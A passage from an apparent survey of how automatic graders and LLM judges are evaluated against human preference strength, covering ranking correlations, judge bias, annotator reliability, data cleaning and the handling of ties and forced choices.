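They also estimated how many prompts a developer needs to detect that one system beats another on 55% of the prompts where they don't tie. With o3 as the reference, the estimate was 1,372, nearly twice as many as Arena-Hard contains. With a typical reference, it was 1,143 if the test used only which system did better on each prompt. Also using preference strength, meaning the size of the difference, lowered that estimate to about 930.

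### What each side concedes

Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and when leaderboards compare leading models of similar quality. Xu and colleagues accept that current evaluations can separate systems that differ widely. Both groups find that graders do worse on close pairs, but they disagree mainly about which pairs researchers should care about.

Brocai and Becker emphasise far pairs because judges still make mistakes there and have the most to gain. Recent evidence supports them on this point. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 compare candidates by a property with a known value. The model's accuracy was near chance when the values were similar and only about 65% when they were furthest apart.

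The test used by Xu and colleagues is closer to the decision a developer makes when choosing between two versions of a model. A high correlation across a wide range of systems is weak evidence that the grader can make that choice.

But two systems that are close overall can still produce some responses that differ clearly. Suppose people see no difference between the systems on 80 of 100 prompts, clearly prefer X on 12 and clearly prefer Y on eight. A judge that gets the 20 clear cases right and calls the rest ties will correctly choose X. If it guesses on the other 80 instead, it will choose X only about two times in three, because the guesses can easily favour Y by more than four.

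Pairs of responses that are far apart in quality can therefore determine which system ranks higher even when the systems are close, as Brocai and Becker's argument suggests. But the mistakes on close pairs cancel only on average, and 100 prompts may be too few for them to cancel. A grader that reports preference strength can give close pairs little weight, so the ranking depends less on those mistakes cancelling.

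### Mistakes that favour one system

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, point out that accuracy on single responses can also mislead because it doesn't show which systems benefit from a judge's mistakes. In the example with seven texts, suppose the judge wrongly prefers G in all six pairs that include it and gets every other pair right. Its accuracy is still 71%, but G moves from last place to first.

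*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges* (2026) ranked search systems using passage relevance labels from several automatic methods. Labels from BM25, which matches words, produced a ranking that correlated negatively with the official one. BM25 gave its highest grades to passages that similar systems tend to retrieve. Labels based on another measure of similarity agreed poorly with human labels on two of the test sets, but still produced rankings with a tau above 0.85 against the official ones.

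In a larger study, Gera and colleagues had 48 judges score answers from 63 systems to 500 prompts. Forty of the judges came from pairing each of ten LLMs with four different instructions, and the other eight were reward models. The best judge's ranking of the systems had a tau of 0.83 with Chatbot Arena's, and a reward model with only eight billion parameters reached 0.82.

The judges that were most accurate on RewardBench's answer pairs were not always the best at ranking systems in JuStRank. This comparison is imperfect because the instructions differed and some reward models may have been tuned to do well on RewardBench. Gao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same human judgements both to measure accuracy on single pairs and to rank the systems. The order of the judges still changed substantially between the two tests, so the difference between RewardBench and JuStRank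 probably isn't due only to their different data.

Gera and colleagues define a judge's bias towards a system as the system's win rate according to the judge minus its win rate according to people, averaged over its rivals. If people prefer a system in 50%, 60% and 70% of its contests with three rivals, and the judge prefers it in 60%, 70% and 80%, the bias is +0.10. Most judges were strongly biased towards Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They were biased against GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges.

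More data doesn't remove a grader's bias, because the errors go in the same direction. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, people placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine systems, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both placed it fourth. People had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems, and Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce that preference reliably in eight of them, even with the largest samples available (at most 100 verdicts per pair). Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts to do so on 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight pairs required 50 or more human votes.

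### Judges that exaggerate the difference

Gera and colleagues also measure decisiveness, or how far a judge exaggerates the differences between systems. When people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, a judge based on Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. To summarise this in one number, α, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve from human win rates to the judge's win rates. The curve is the cumulative beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. If α is 1, the judge's win rates match the human ones on average. If α is 2, a human win rate of 80% becomes 90%, and if α is below 1, the judge's win rates are closer to 50% than people's.

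Decisiveness can look like bias, since a judge that exaggerates overrates every strong system and underrates every weak one. Gera and colleagues therefore corrected for decisiveness before measuring how much a judge's bias varied from one system to another. Across the judges, ranking quality correlated at 0.55 with decisiveness and -0.56 with this variation in bias. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (-0.07).

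These results show why a good ranking isn't evidence that a grader measures preference strength accurately. A decisive grader can get the order right while misstating every win rate, an error that comparing its confidence with that of humans would penalise. Exaggerating win rates can even help with ranking, because a larger lead can be detected with fewer responses.

However, the correlation of 0.55 doesn't prove that exaggeration improves rankings. Random error alone could produce such a correlation, because a judge that often answers at random has win rates close to 0.50 and also ranks systems badly. Gera and colleagues suggest that the human win rates may also be less extreme because the votes came from many people with different tastes.

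### Rankings checked against correct answers

Human rankings can reflect style as well as quality, so a judge might match them for the wrong reasons. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, avoided this by using five benchmarks with known answers. They removed the multiple-choice options and had an LLM pick the answer it thought more likely to be correct, without seeing the solution. They then fitted Bradley-Terry scores and compared the resulting ranking with the models' actual accuracy.

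With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, tau was between 0.82 and 0.88 on four benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it was 0.56. The judge could answer only 4.9% of those questions itself, yet its comparisons still contained some useful information. When it marked each answer as right or wrong, tau was only 0.24. Comparisons also beat direct marking for two of the three other weak judges on SimpleQA, but the resulting rankings were sometimes poor, with a tau of 0.16 for Phi-4.

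In almost 58% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so neither was better on correctness. The rankings were good despite these pairs, which supports Brocai and Becker's argument. Removing these pairs improved some of the rankings further. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of model pairs in the wrong order fell from 7.4% to 3.4%.

A ranking based only on the judge's choices on these pairs still had an average tau of 0.68, so the choices were not just noise. Remeli and Hardt traced part of this to models that kept repeating themselves after giving an answer. Another judge, o3, chose repetitive answers less often, and the models that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate. When they added repetition to one of two equally correct or equally incorrect answers, the chance that o3 chose that answer fell from 65% to 29%. If the more accurate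 models had been the repetitive ones, the same preference would have made the ranking worse.

Remeli and Hardt removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which made the rest easier to rank. Restoring them on GSM8K increased the number of models from 27 to 41 but lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. The small drop is reassuring about the overall ranking, but tau averages over hundreds of pairs and can hide poor performance on the closest ones. The study also can't show whether the judges measured preference strength, because the benchmarks only record whether an answer is correct.

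### Which mistakes does the correlation reveal?

The nine systems in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* make only 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 and one of 0.67 differ by just four pairs. For every judge in that study, placing the same number of mistakes at random could have produced a similar tau. The ranking alone therefore couldn't show that some judges favoured particular companies' models, although a direct comparison of win rates did.

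Kendall's tau can also give the same score to one large displacement and several small ones. In Remeli and Hardt's example, a ranking of ten models either puts the best model in sixth place or swaps five pairs of neighbours. Both errors put five pairs in the wrong order and give a tau of 0.78, but Spearman's rho is 0.82 for the large displacement and 0.94 for the swaps. Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, even though a developer who will use only the best model may not care about the order of the rest.

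*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which discusses LLM judges in search, recommends reporting agreement on individual labels as well as the correlation between rankings, because a judge should remain reliable for future systems, which may produce kinds of output that the tested systems did not. For graded preferences, a researcher could report the grader's accuracy on far pairs and on close pairs, and its bias towards each system. These figures would help a developer decide whether a grader that ranked old systems well can be trusted with a new one.

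## Whether people can report preference strength reliably

Strength-weighted accuracy, correlation with graded preferences and weighted kappa all treat the human grades as correct. If the same person would call an answer "much better" today and "slightly better" tomorrow, these measures partly test whether an automatic grader can match random variation in the human grades. Counting only which response people prefer would then be safer. Anyone who uses the grades therefore needs evidence that they are reliable, but the agreement figures usually published with data sets are weaker evidence than they seem.

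### Agreement before and after cleaning

In HelpSteer2-Preference, where three to five annotators graded each pair from -3 to +3 without a tie option, quadratic-weighted kappa between annotators was 0.489 on the raw grades. Wang and colleagues then cleaned the data in three steps:

1. For each pair, keep the three grades that are closest together.
2. Drop the pair if those three grades still span more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs.
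3. Average the three grades and round to a whole number. Drop the pair if the result is zero, as it was for 22% of the remaining pairs.

Kappa rose to 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 after the third. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outliers effectively improves agreement. But the procedure selects grades because they agree, so agreement is bound to rise. If five annotators give +3, +3, +3, -3 and -3, the procedure keeps the three +3s and records a unanimous "much better", although two of the five strongly preferred the other response.

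Even random grades would look reliable after this treatment. If three annotators chose their grades by rolling a die, 28% of pairs would survive the second step. With five such annotators, every pair would survive, because at least three of the five grades must have the same sign, and three grades with the same sign can't span more than two points. Weighted kappa would be zero on the raw grades but between 0.76 and 0.89 on the surviving ones, depending on the number of annotators and on how the researcher measures the distance between grades.

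The third step raises kappa for a different reason. It removes pairs from the middle of the scale, so the remaining grades are further apart on average and chance agreement is lower. The removed pairs are also the ones that graders find hardest.

The cleaning makes sense for its original purpose of training reward models on clear examples. But 0.843 and 0.878 measure agreement among grades that were selected for agreeing, and only 0.489 measures how well annotators agreed before the cleaning. The larger successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has the same problem. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for it, which they partly attribute to removing outliers and pairs with high disagreement.

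Uncleaned grades from other sources agree even less. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations for two data sets and found a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for the rating differences in HelpSteer2.

### Agreement about direction or about strength?

Even the weighted kappa of 0.489 doesn't show that annotators agree on strength, because it also rises when they agree on which response is better. If two annotators preferred the same response in about 80% of pairs and chose the strength at random, their weighted kappa would be about 0.49. Agreement of 80% would be high by the standards of earlier data sets. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and 72.6% among annotators at OpenAI. The HelpSteer2 annotators may therefore have agreed somewhat on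 strength, but a single kappa can't establish this.

A direct test would check whether two annotators' strength ratings are correlated across the pairs where both prefer the same response. Zhang and colleagues have released the individual annotations for both of their data sets, so other researchers could run this test.

The correlation of 0.90 between the grades in HelpSteer2-Preference and differences in helpfulness ratings doesn't establish that people report preference strength reliably either. Someone who misread a response would probably misjudge it both times, and getting the direction right can be enough to produce a correlation of nearly 0.9, as it was for grader R.

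Some of the consistent preferences in 45.5% of equally rated pairs are probably real, but chance could produce many of them, so they don't prove that annotators reliably detect small differences either. If three annotators see no difference and each picks a "slightly better" response by tossing a coin, all three will agree a quarter of the time. With four annotators, at least three will agree 62.5% of the time, and the cleaning will discard the fourth.

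The order of the responses also seems to have influenced slight preferences most. Across the data set, the second response won 41.6% of pairs and the first won 36.5%. Most of that gap comes from "slightly better" grades, which favoured the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. Stronger models may have written the second response more often, but annotators may also have favoured the response they read last when they saw little difference.

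### Asking the same person twice

Agreement between people can be low even when everyone reports their own preferences perfectly, because tastes differ. Asking the same person the same question twice avoids this problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using this method to monitor annotators, by checking each annotator's first label against their second.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a repeat test in which "much better" verdicts were more stable than "slightly better" ones, but the test covered only 46 "much better" and 29 "slightly better" verdicts. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from -7 to +37 percentage points. The published test also counts people as consistent if they chose the same side again, even if they changed from "much better" to "slightly better". It therefore measures how well stated strength predicts a stable direction, not whether the strength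 itself is stable.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some annotators have no preference to report. The paper draws on survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and answered anyway. An annotator who has to choose between two routine greetings may likewise have no preference.

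To show that this matters in practice, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data. This reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These effects are large, but the removed answers were not necessarily meaningless, because inconsistent annotators may also hold different views from the other annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better. They worry most about abstract or value-laden questions, such as whether a response is politically neutral.

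They also point out that two annotators can each be consistent enough to pass a repeat test while their grades measure different things. For example, one may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

Annotators in Whitfill and Slocum's study reported that giving amounts of money instead of grades took only about 6 to 10% longer than making a simple choice. The researchers propose dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, so that annotators who give larger amounts don't count for more. This also removes any real difference in how much annotators care. The researchers checked data quality in three ways, by examining the distribution of the amounts, two example pairs and the errors of trained models. None of these checks had an annotator value the same pair twice, so the reliability of the amounts is still unknown.

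### Three signals of strength on MultiPref

Some signals of strength don't depend on what a single annotator says about it. Kaufmann and colleagues compared three signals on MultiPref:

- **Agreement:** how far the four annotators favour the same response.
- **Stated strength:** whether the annotator called the preference clear or slight.
- **Response time:** how long the annotator took, on the assumption that people decide faster when their preference is strong.

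The researchers trained reward models with their method, ResponseRank, which sorts a small group of pairs from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the model to give larger score differences to the pairs at the top. For stated strength and response time, it compares only pairs judged by the same annotator, so that a slow reader doesn't appear to have weak preferences. The baseline was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which ignores preference strength. They also trained a model on random orderings.

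The table gives the average score on RewardBench 2 over 30 training runs.

| Signal of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |

Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped, and it also matched the baseline's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength improved the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because stated strength is noisy and because there were more slight preferences than clear ones, which left a third of the pairs with no partner of a different strength to be ranked against. For those pairs, the method is the same as ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

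Stated strength still did much better than a random order, which suggests it contains some information. Part of the advantage may come from the unpaired third, since those pairs couldn't mislead the model. The small gain over the baseline is therefore weak evidence against stated strength, especially as the annotators had only two levels.

It is also hard to tell why agreement did well, because the agreement score includes stated strength. The researchers count a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, make votes for the other response negative, and average the votes of four people. The other two signals come from only one person. The experiment therefore shows that four graded opinions are more useful than one, but not that consensus measures strength better than people's own reports.

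Response time did no better than random order. Kaufmann and colleagues think this is probably because annotators also had to rate separate qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision. The data partly support this. Time correlated at 0.47 with the length of the text for a typical annotator, but only at -0.05 with consensus across the whole data set. Comparing times only within each annotator strengthened the correlation with consensus slightly, to -0.08. The method had worked with simulated response times, so a simpler task where people only click on the better response might give a different result.

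Researchers can also infer preference strength from reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues trained ten models on the same human choices and averaged the score difference between the chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, but on only 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero. It agreed on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, where the models favoured the rejected response. Inferred strength is therefore useful for finding doubtful labels, but not as a standard for testing graders, because reward models are themselves graders.

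### What a 70/30 split can hide

Suppose 70% of votes favour answer A. Everyone may have the same weak preference for A and choose it seven times out of ten, or voters may be split into two camps with firm, opposite views. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous votes between two options can distinguish these cases. They also consider people who have no preference but must choose. The table gives one example of each.

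| | Shared weak preference | Two camps | Hidden ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people choose | Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 40% always pick A, 60% toss a coin |
| Votes for A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two people disagree | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| One person gives different answers when asked twice | 42% | 0% | 30% |
| People who would choose a tie | 0% | 0% | 60% |

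Repeated questions distinguish the cases because only lasting differences between people make two people disagree more often than one person disagrees with their earlier answer. Saravanan and colleagues code a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as -1, and define persistent disagreement as the variance between people's average answers. They show that:

disagreement between people - disagreement within one person = persistent disagreement / 2

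The left side is 0.42 for the two camps, so persistent disagreement is 0.84. Persistent disagreement is zero for the shared weak preference. Offering a tie option identifies people who have no preference.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent, apart from their underlying preference. Someone who remembers the first answer may just repeat it, which would make a weak preference look firm. A stable preference can also be slight, since a person may always prefer shorter responses without caring much about length. Repeated questions therefore measure stability, and researchers still need grades or amounts of money to measure intensity.

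Averaging graded preferences can bring back the ambiguity between slight preference and disagreement. In Kaufmann and colleagues' agreement score, four slight preferences for A give 0.5, as do three clear preferences for A and one clear preference for B.

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which response was better, with at least one expressing a significant preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They examined samples of these pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to differences in taste or interpretation. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. This suggests lasting differences between annotators, such as a preference for detailed or short answers. However, the researchers inferred the causes from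 the text and didn't ask the annotators again, so the study doesn't show that length caused the disagreements or that the same annotator would make the same choice later.

In two smaller studies with a tie option, most disagreements were between a tie and a clear choice. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were of this kind. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people compared research ideas. They gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. These results fit weak preferences better than strong, opposing ones.

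HelpSteer2-Preference probably contains both kinds of disagreement. After the second cleaning step, a pair can average to zero only if its grades mix +1 and -1, so the 22% of pairs that average to zero reflect slight preferences in opposite directions. The pairs removed in that step had grades further apart, and some of them may have divided people with firm, opposing preferences. A test set that omits both kinds is easier for a grader than the questions people ask.

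### How human noise limits a grader's score

A grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If people choose A 70% of the time, a grader that always picks A will match a single vote 70% of the time, and no grader that sees only the question and the answers can do better. Two people will match each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two LLM judges gave the same verdict as a human in 63.7% and 65.0% of comparisons, compared with 44% for two humans.

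A researcher can still estimate the limit from repeated labels. Suppose people have two options and any two of them agree on a share a of pairs. The highest possible accuracy against a single person's choice then lies between:

a and (1 + √(2a - 1)) / 2

With the 72.6% agreement reported for OpenAI's annotators, the limit on a grader's accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if the split is the same on every pair. A grader with 75% accuracy on such data might have anywhere from almost no room for improvement to nine percentage points. More labels per pair would narrow the range by showing how often people are nearly unanimous.

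The highest accuracy a grader can reach depends on whether it is told whose preference it is predicting. If 70% of people always prefer one response and 30% always prefer the other, a grader with that information could be right every time, while a grader without it can't exceed 70%. The right basis for estimating the limit is therefore repeated labels from the same person for a personalised grader, and labels from different people for a general one.

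For a correlation, let ρ be the correlation between two people's grades for the same pairs. The best possible grader gives each pair the average grade that everyone would give it. Its correlation with one person's grades is √ρ. If the researcher averages the grades of k people, the limit rises to:

√(kρ / (1 + (k - 1)ρ))

Weighted kappa is a reasonable substitute for ρ when annotators use the scale in similar ways. The next table shows the results of the two formulas on the uncleaned data.

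| Human grades | Weighted kappa | Limit, one person's grades | Limit, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.268 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| HelpSteer2, rating differences | 0.389 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

A grader with a correlation of 0.60 against single HelpSteer2-Preference grades would therefore have reached 86% of the highest possible correlation. If the researcher used the cleaned kappa of 0.878 instead, the limit would appear to be 0.94, and the same grader would seem to have reached only 64% of it. The researcher has to estimate the limit from grades that went through the same selection as the test data.

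These formulas also assume that different people's errors are independent. If most annotators favour the response they read last, the formulas will count the agreement this habit produces as real preference.

Noise in human ratings doesn't explain every low score for an automatic grader. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people rated 300 generated answers, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The highest correlation a grader could be expected to reach with one person's ratings is then 0.98, so human noise doesn't explain the automatic judges' large errors in that study. But those people rated single answers, and high agreement about the quality of answers to many different questions doesn't guarantee agreement about how much better one of two similar answers is.

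Magnitude correlation needs its own upper limit, based on how well two people's strength ratings agree when direction is ignored. The kappas in the table can't provide it, because much of the agreement they measure may be about direction. Until researchers calculate that limit from the individual annotations, a low magnitude correlation could reflect a problem with either the grader or the human ratings.

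## What changes when graded judgements are reduced to two options

Researchers who doubt people's strength ratings can ignore them and keep only the winner of each pair. Many without such doubts also do this for convenience, because pairwise accuracy and ordinary Bradley-Terry training need only a preferred response. Researchers can turn grades or multiple votes into a single winner in several ways, each of which discards different information.

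| Reduction | What it discards | What the researcher can still measure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the sign of each grade | The strength of each preference | Pairwise accuracy and the ranking of systems |
| Drop slight preferences | The closest pairs | Accuracy on clear preferences |
| Drop ties | How often people see no difference | Accuracy on the other pairs, but not tie-aware accuracy |
| Take the majority vote | How many people disagreed | Accuracy against the majority, but not whether the grader's confidence matches the vote share |
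| Subtract separate ratings | Differences smaller than one step of the rating scale | All the measures, though many pairs will tie |

If only the sign of each human judgement is kept, P and Q, two of the imaginary graders from the first section, get the same result on every measure, including correlation. When people prefer the first response, each grader's three score differences are +3, +2 and -1, and when people prefer the second, they are -3, -2 and +1. P's mistakes are on the slightest preferences and Q's are on the strongest, but the signs don't record how strong a preference is.

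### Dropping slight preferences

Other researchers keep only the clear preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this because people were so inconsistent in repeating their slight preferences. In the example, this removes the pairs graded +1 and -1. P's accuracy rises from 4/6 to 4/4, while Q's falls from 4/6 to 2/4. Removing the two strongest pairs instead, to make the test harder, would give P 2/4 and Q 4/4.

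The graders are the same in all three cases, but the researcher is measuring different things. Accuracy on all pairs estimates how often a grader agrees with people in general, while accuracy on clear preferences estimates how often it avoids serious mistakes. Either may be useful, but accuracies from differently filtered sets can't be compared. The helpfulness reward model that Touvron and colleagues trained was right on 63.2% of all helpfulness pairs and 80.7% of the "significantly better" ones. Another model with 75% accuracy on an unfiltered set could easily be better, even though 75% is lower than 80.7%.

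### Dropping ties

Ties can be a poor guide to which system is better. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring ties when updating the ratings of chat models improved predictions of later votes by 1 to 3%. This is a good reason to drop ties when ranking models, but not when testing whether a grader can recognise equally good answers.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) also drops ties, on the grounds that votes with a winner contain the most information about which system people prefer. Among pairs of systems on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 untied votes, the median share of ties was 11.4% overall but 21.1% where neither system won more than 60% of the untied votes. Dropping ties therefore tends to remove a larger share of votes from close comparisons.

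Lee then tested how the treatment of ties affects a close comparison, using the tenth percentile of the margins between systems. The margin is how far the win share is from 50%.

| Treatment of ties | Margin, percentage points | Votes needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 13.3 | 186 |
| Count half a vote for each side | 10.5 | 300 |
| Count every tie against the same system | 9.3 | 385 |

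Lee concludes that dropping ties gives a best-case estimate, but most of the apparent reduction in votes compared with using half-votes comes from how the study counts them. The 186 votes don't include the ties that the researcher would collect and discard. The first two margins imply that about a fifth of votes are ties, so the researcher would have to collect about 235 votes to get 186 with a winner. The estimate of 300 for half-votes treats them as if they varied as much as wins and losses. Correcting for this lowers it to about 235 too.

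How ties are handled matters more for the reported margin. Suppose one system beats another 55 to 45 with no ties, and a different system beats its rival 11 to 9 with 80 ties. Dropping ties gives both winners a win share of 55%, while counting each tie as half a win for each system gives them 55% and 51%.

Leaving out the tie option causes a similar problem for reward models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a model trained on forced choices will misjudge preference strength if people would really have called some pairs ties. The argument uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model with ties:

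P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(-(s_A - s_B)))

A larger θ means more ties, and θ = 1 gives the ordinary model. If θ is 2 and the gap between the hidden scores is 1, A wins 57.6% of the time, B wins 15.5%, and 26.9% of comparisons are ties. If people have to choose and pick at random when they see no difference, A's share is 71%, and the ordinary formula gives a gap of 0.90. If the researcher drops the ties instead, A's share is 79%, and the same formula gives a gap of 1.31.

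### When each grader drops its own ties

Dropping pairs that a grader rates as ties is riskier, because each grader is then tested on its own set of pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared three LLM judges with about 3,060 human votes from Chatbot Arena. It counted a judge's verdict as a tie if swapping the order of the two answers changed it.

| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Votes left without ties |
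|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 |

Without ties, the judges are only four points apart. But GPT-4 picked the winner that humans chose about 1,690 times, compared with about 1,300 for GPT-3.5 and 1,240 for Claude.

Dropping ties can reverse the ranking of two graders. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 with a method that scores answers by the relevant facts they contain. GPT-4.1 rarely called a tie. It picked the answer humans preferred 2,298 times and the other answer 1,102 times, compared with 1,862 and 817 times for the fact-based method. Without ties, the fact-based method is slightly more accurate, at 69.5% against 67.6%. If each of a grader's ties counts as half right, as a random guess would be on average, GPT-4.1 scores higher.

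The effect is also large in the relevance test by Yu and colleagues, where the two passages in every pair had different human grades. The four models tied between 24% and just over 45% of pairs, but each was more than 85% accurate on the rest. A judge that tied 45% of pairs and got 85% of the others right would identify the more relevant passage in 47% of all pairs.

Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in LLM answers, had eight LLM judges compare the same pairs. Large differences in how often they called ties affected both their raw agreement with one another and their kappas.

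*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* argues that a grader is right to call a tie when people don't commit to either answer, but loses useful information by doing so when people agree on a winner. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they keep the pairs that people tied. They should therefore test all graders on the same pairs, chosen using human judgements alone, and count a grader's tie as half right when people have a preference.

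### Majority votes

Taking the majority vote makes a two-to-one decision look the same as a unanimous one. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a majority of three randomly chosen people will still pick B 35% of the time. The split also contains useful information, since agreement between annotators was the only signal of strength that clearly improved the reward models of Kaufmann and colleagues.

The winner can also depend on whether the researcher counts votes or averages the grades. If three people give +1, +1 and -3, the first response wins the vote but the average favours the second. A majority vote would have produced a winner in pairs graded -1, -1 and +1, which Wang and colleagues dropped from HelpSteer2-Preference.

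Some researchers keep only pairs on which people agree. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that judge text, images and other media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus. Wang, Zhang and Choi calculated accuracy on only the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench pairs that had unanimous votes.

Keeping only pairs with unanimous votes makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves a disproportionate share of easy pairs. With three voters, a pair on which 90% of people prefer A gets a unanimous vote 73% of the time, compared with 28% for a pair on which 60% prefer A. The judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs will probably overestimate its accuracy on all pairs. Wang, Zhang and Choi avoided this problem for their other measure, squared error, by comparing the judge's output with the share of votes on all 1,814 pairs.

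### Pairs from separate ratings

When people rate each response separately, the researcher can subtract the ratings to find a winner. The same person should rate both responses, because otherwise the difference may only mean that one rater is stricter. Even then, a coarse scale produces many ties. Brocai and Becker used student essays rated on a six-point scale, and 28.2% of pairs had equal ratings.

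Brocai and Becker treat these ties as differences too small for the scale to record. Five of their six judges gave the same verdict on 62 to 78% of the tied pairs when the essays swapped places, so they weren't choosing at random. This is only weak evidence of real differences in quality, because a consistent judge can still be wrong.

Dropping the tied pairs raised the correlation between the judges' rankings and the human ranking by 0.01 to 0.06. This could make a weaker judge look better than a stronger one if the two were scored on different sets of pairs. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.753 without the tied pairs, while Gemma-3-12B, the best judge, scored 0.735 with them. When both were scored on the same pairs, Gemma-3-12B was ahead with or without the ties. The improvement also depends on human ratings, which a developer ranking new essays wouldn't have.

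Chen and colleagues keep tied pairs when they convert scores to preferences, and count a tied pair as correct only if people and the judge both tie it. GPT-4o-mini scored 35% on their set of research reports without a reference or list of criteria. Tossing a coin would also score below 50% if people tied some of the pairs, because a coin toss never produces a tie.

### When more than one answer is defensible

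People sometimes have to choose one answer when they think several are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the choice of an LLM judge. For example, a comment might be toxic between strangers but harmless between friends. If people can only label it "toxic" or "not toxic", they have to pick one, even if both seem defensible.

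Forced choices provably can't show which answers people consider reasonable, unless people can also choose any combination of answers. Suppose 35% of people call a comment toxic and 65% call it harmless. If each person would accept only the answer they chose, 35% consider "toxic" a reasonable answer. If half of those who chose "harmless" would also accept "toxic", the figure is 67.5%. The forced choices are the same in both cases, but a developer who blocks comments when most people consider "toxic" a reasonable answer would block this one only in the second case.

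Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial LLMs as judges on 11 tasks, such as rating the relevance, factual consistency or toxicity of a text. They prompted each judge to pick one answer and, separately, to list every reasonable answer, sampling ten responses per item. The judges differed in which answer they picked when more than one was reasonable. When a judge had picked "not fluent" for a summary, the estimated chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from about 0.10 to 0.53, depending on the judge. A judge can therefore accept the same answers as people but pick a different one when forced to choose, or pick the same one even though it accepts different answers.

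The researchers then picked the best judge by each agreement measure and tested how well it filtered outputs or estimated how common a property was. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight. But Mistral Small was the best judge for filtering, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's decisions were.

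The 30% figure depends on an assumption about which other answers people would have accepted. The data contained only forced human choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated those other answers, varying the assumption across the range they had found among the LLMs. The study therefore shows how badly forced choices could mislead a developer, but not how often they do so in practice.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend four ways to reduce the problem:

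- **Define an option for uncertain cases.** This could be "maybe" for a single answer or "tie" for a comparison, with instructions on when to use it.
- **Otherwise, ask for every reasonable answer.** The researcher can then compare how often people and the judge include each option, using squared error.
- **Supplement existing forced choices.** Collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items worked almost as well in the experiments as having both for every item.
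- **If only forced choices are available, compare the full distributions.** The best measure of this kind was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σh × ln(h/j), where h and j are the shares of people and of the judge's answers that chose each option. It heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives an answer many people chose.

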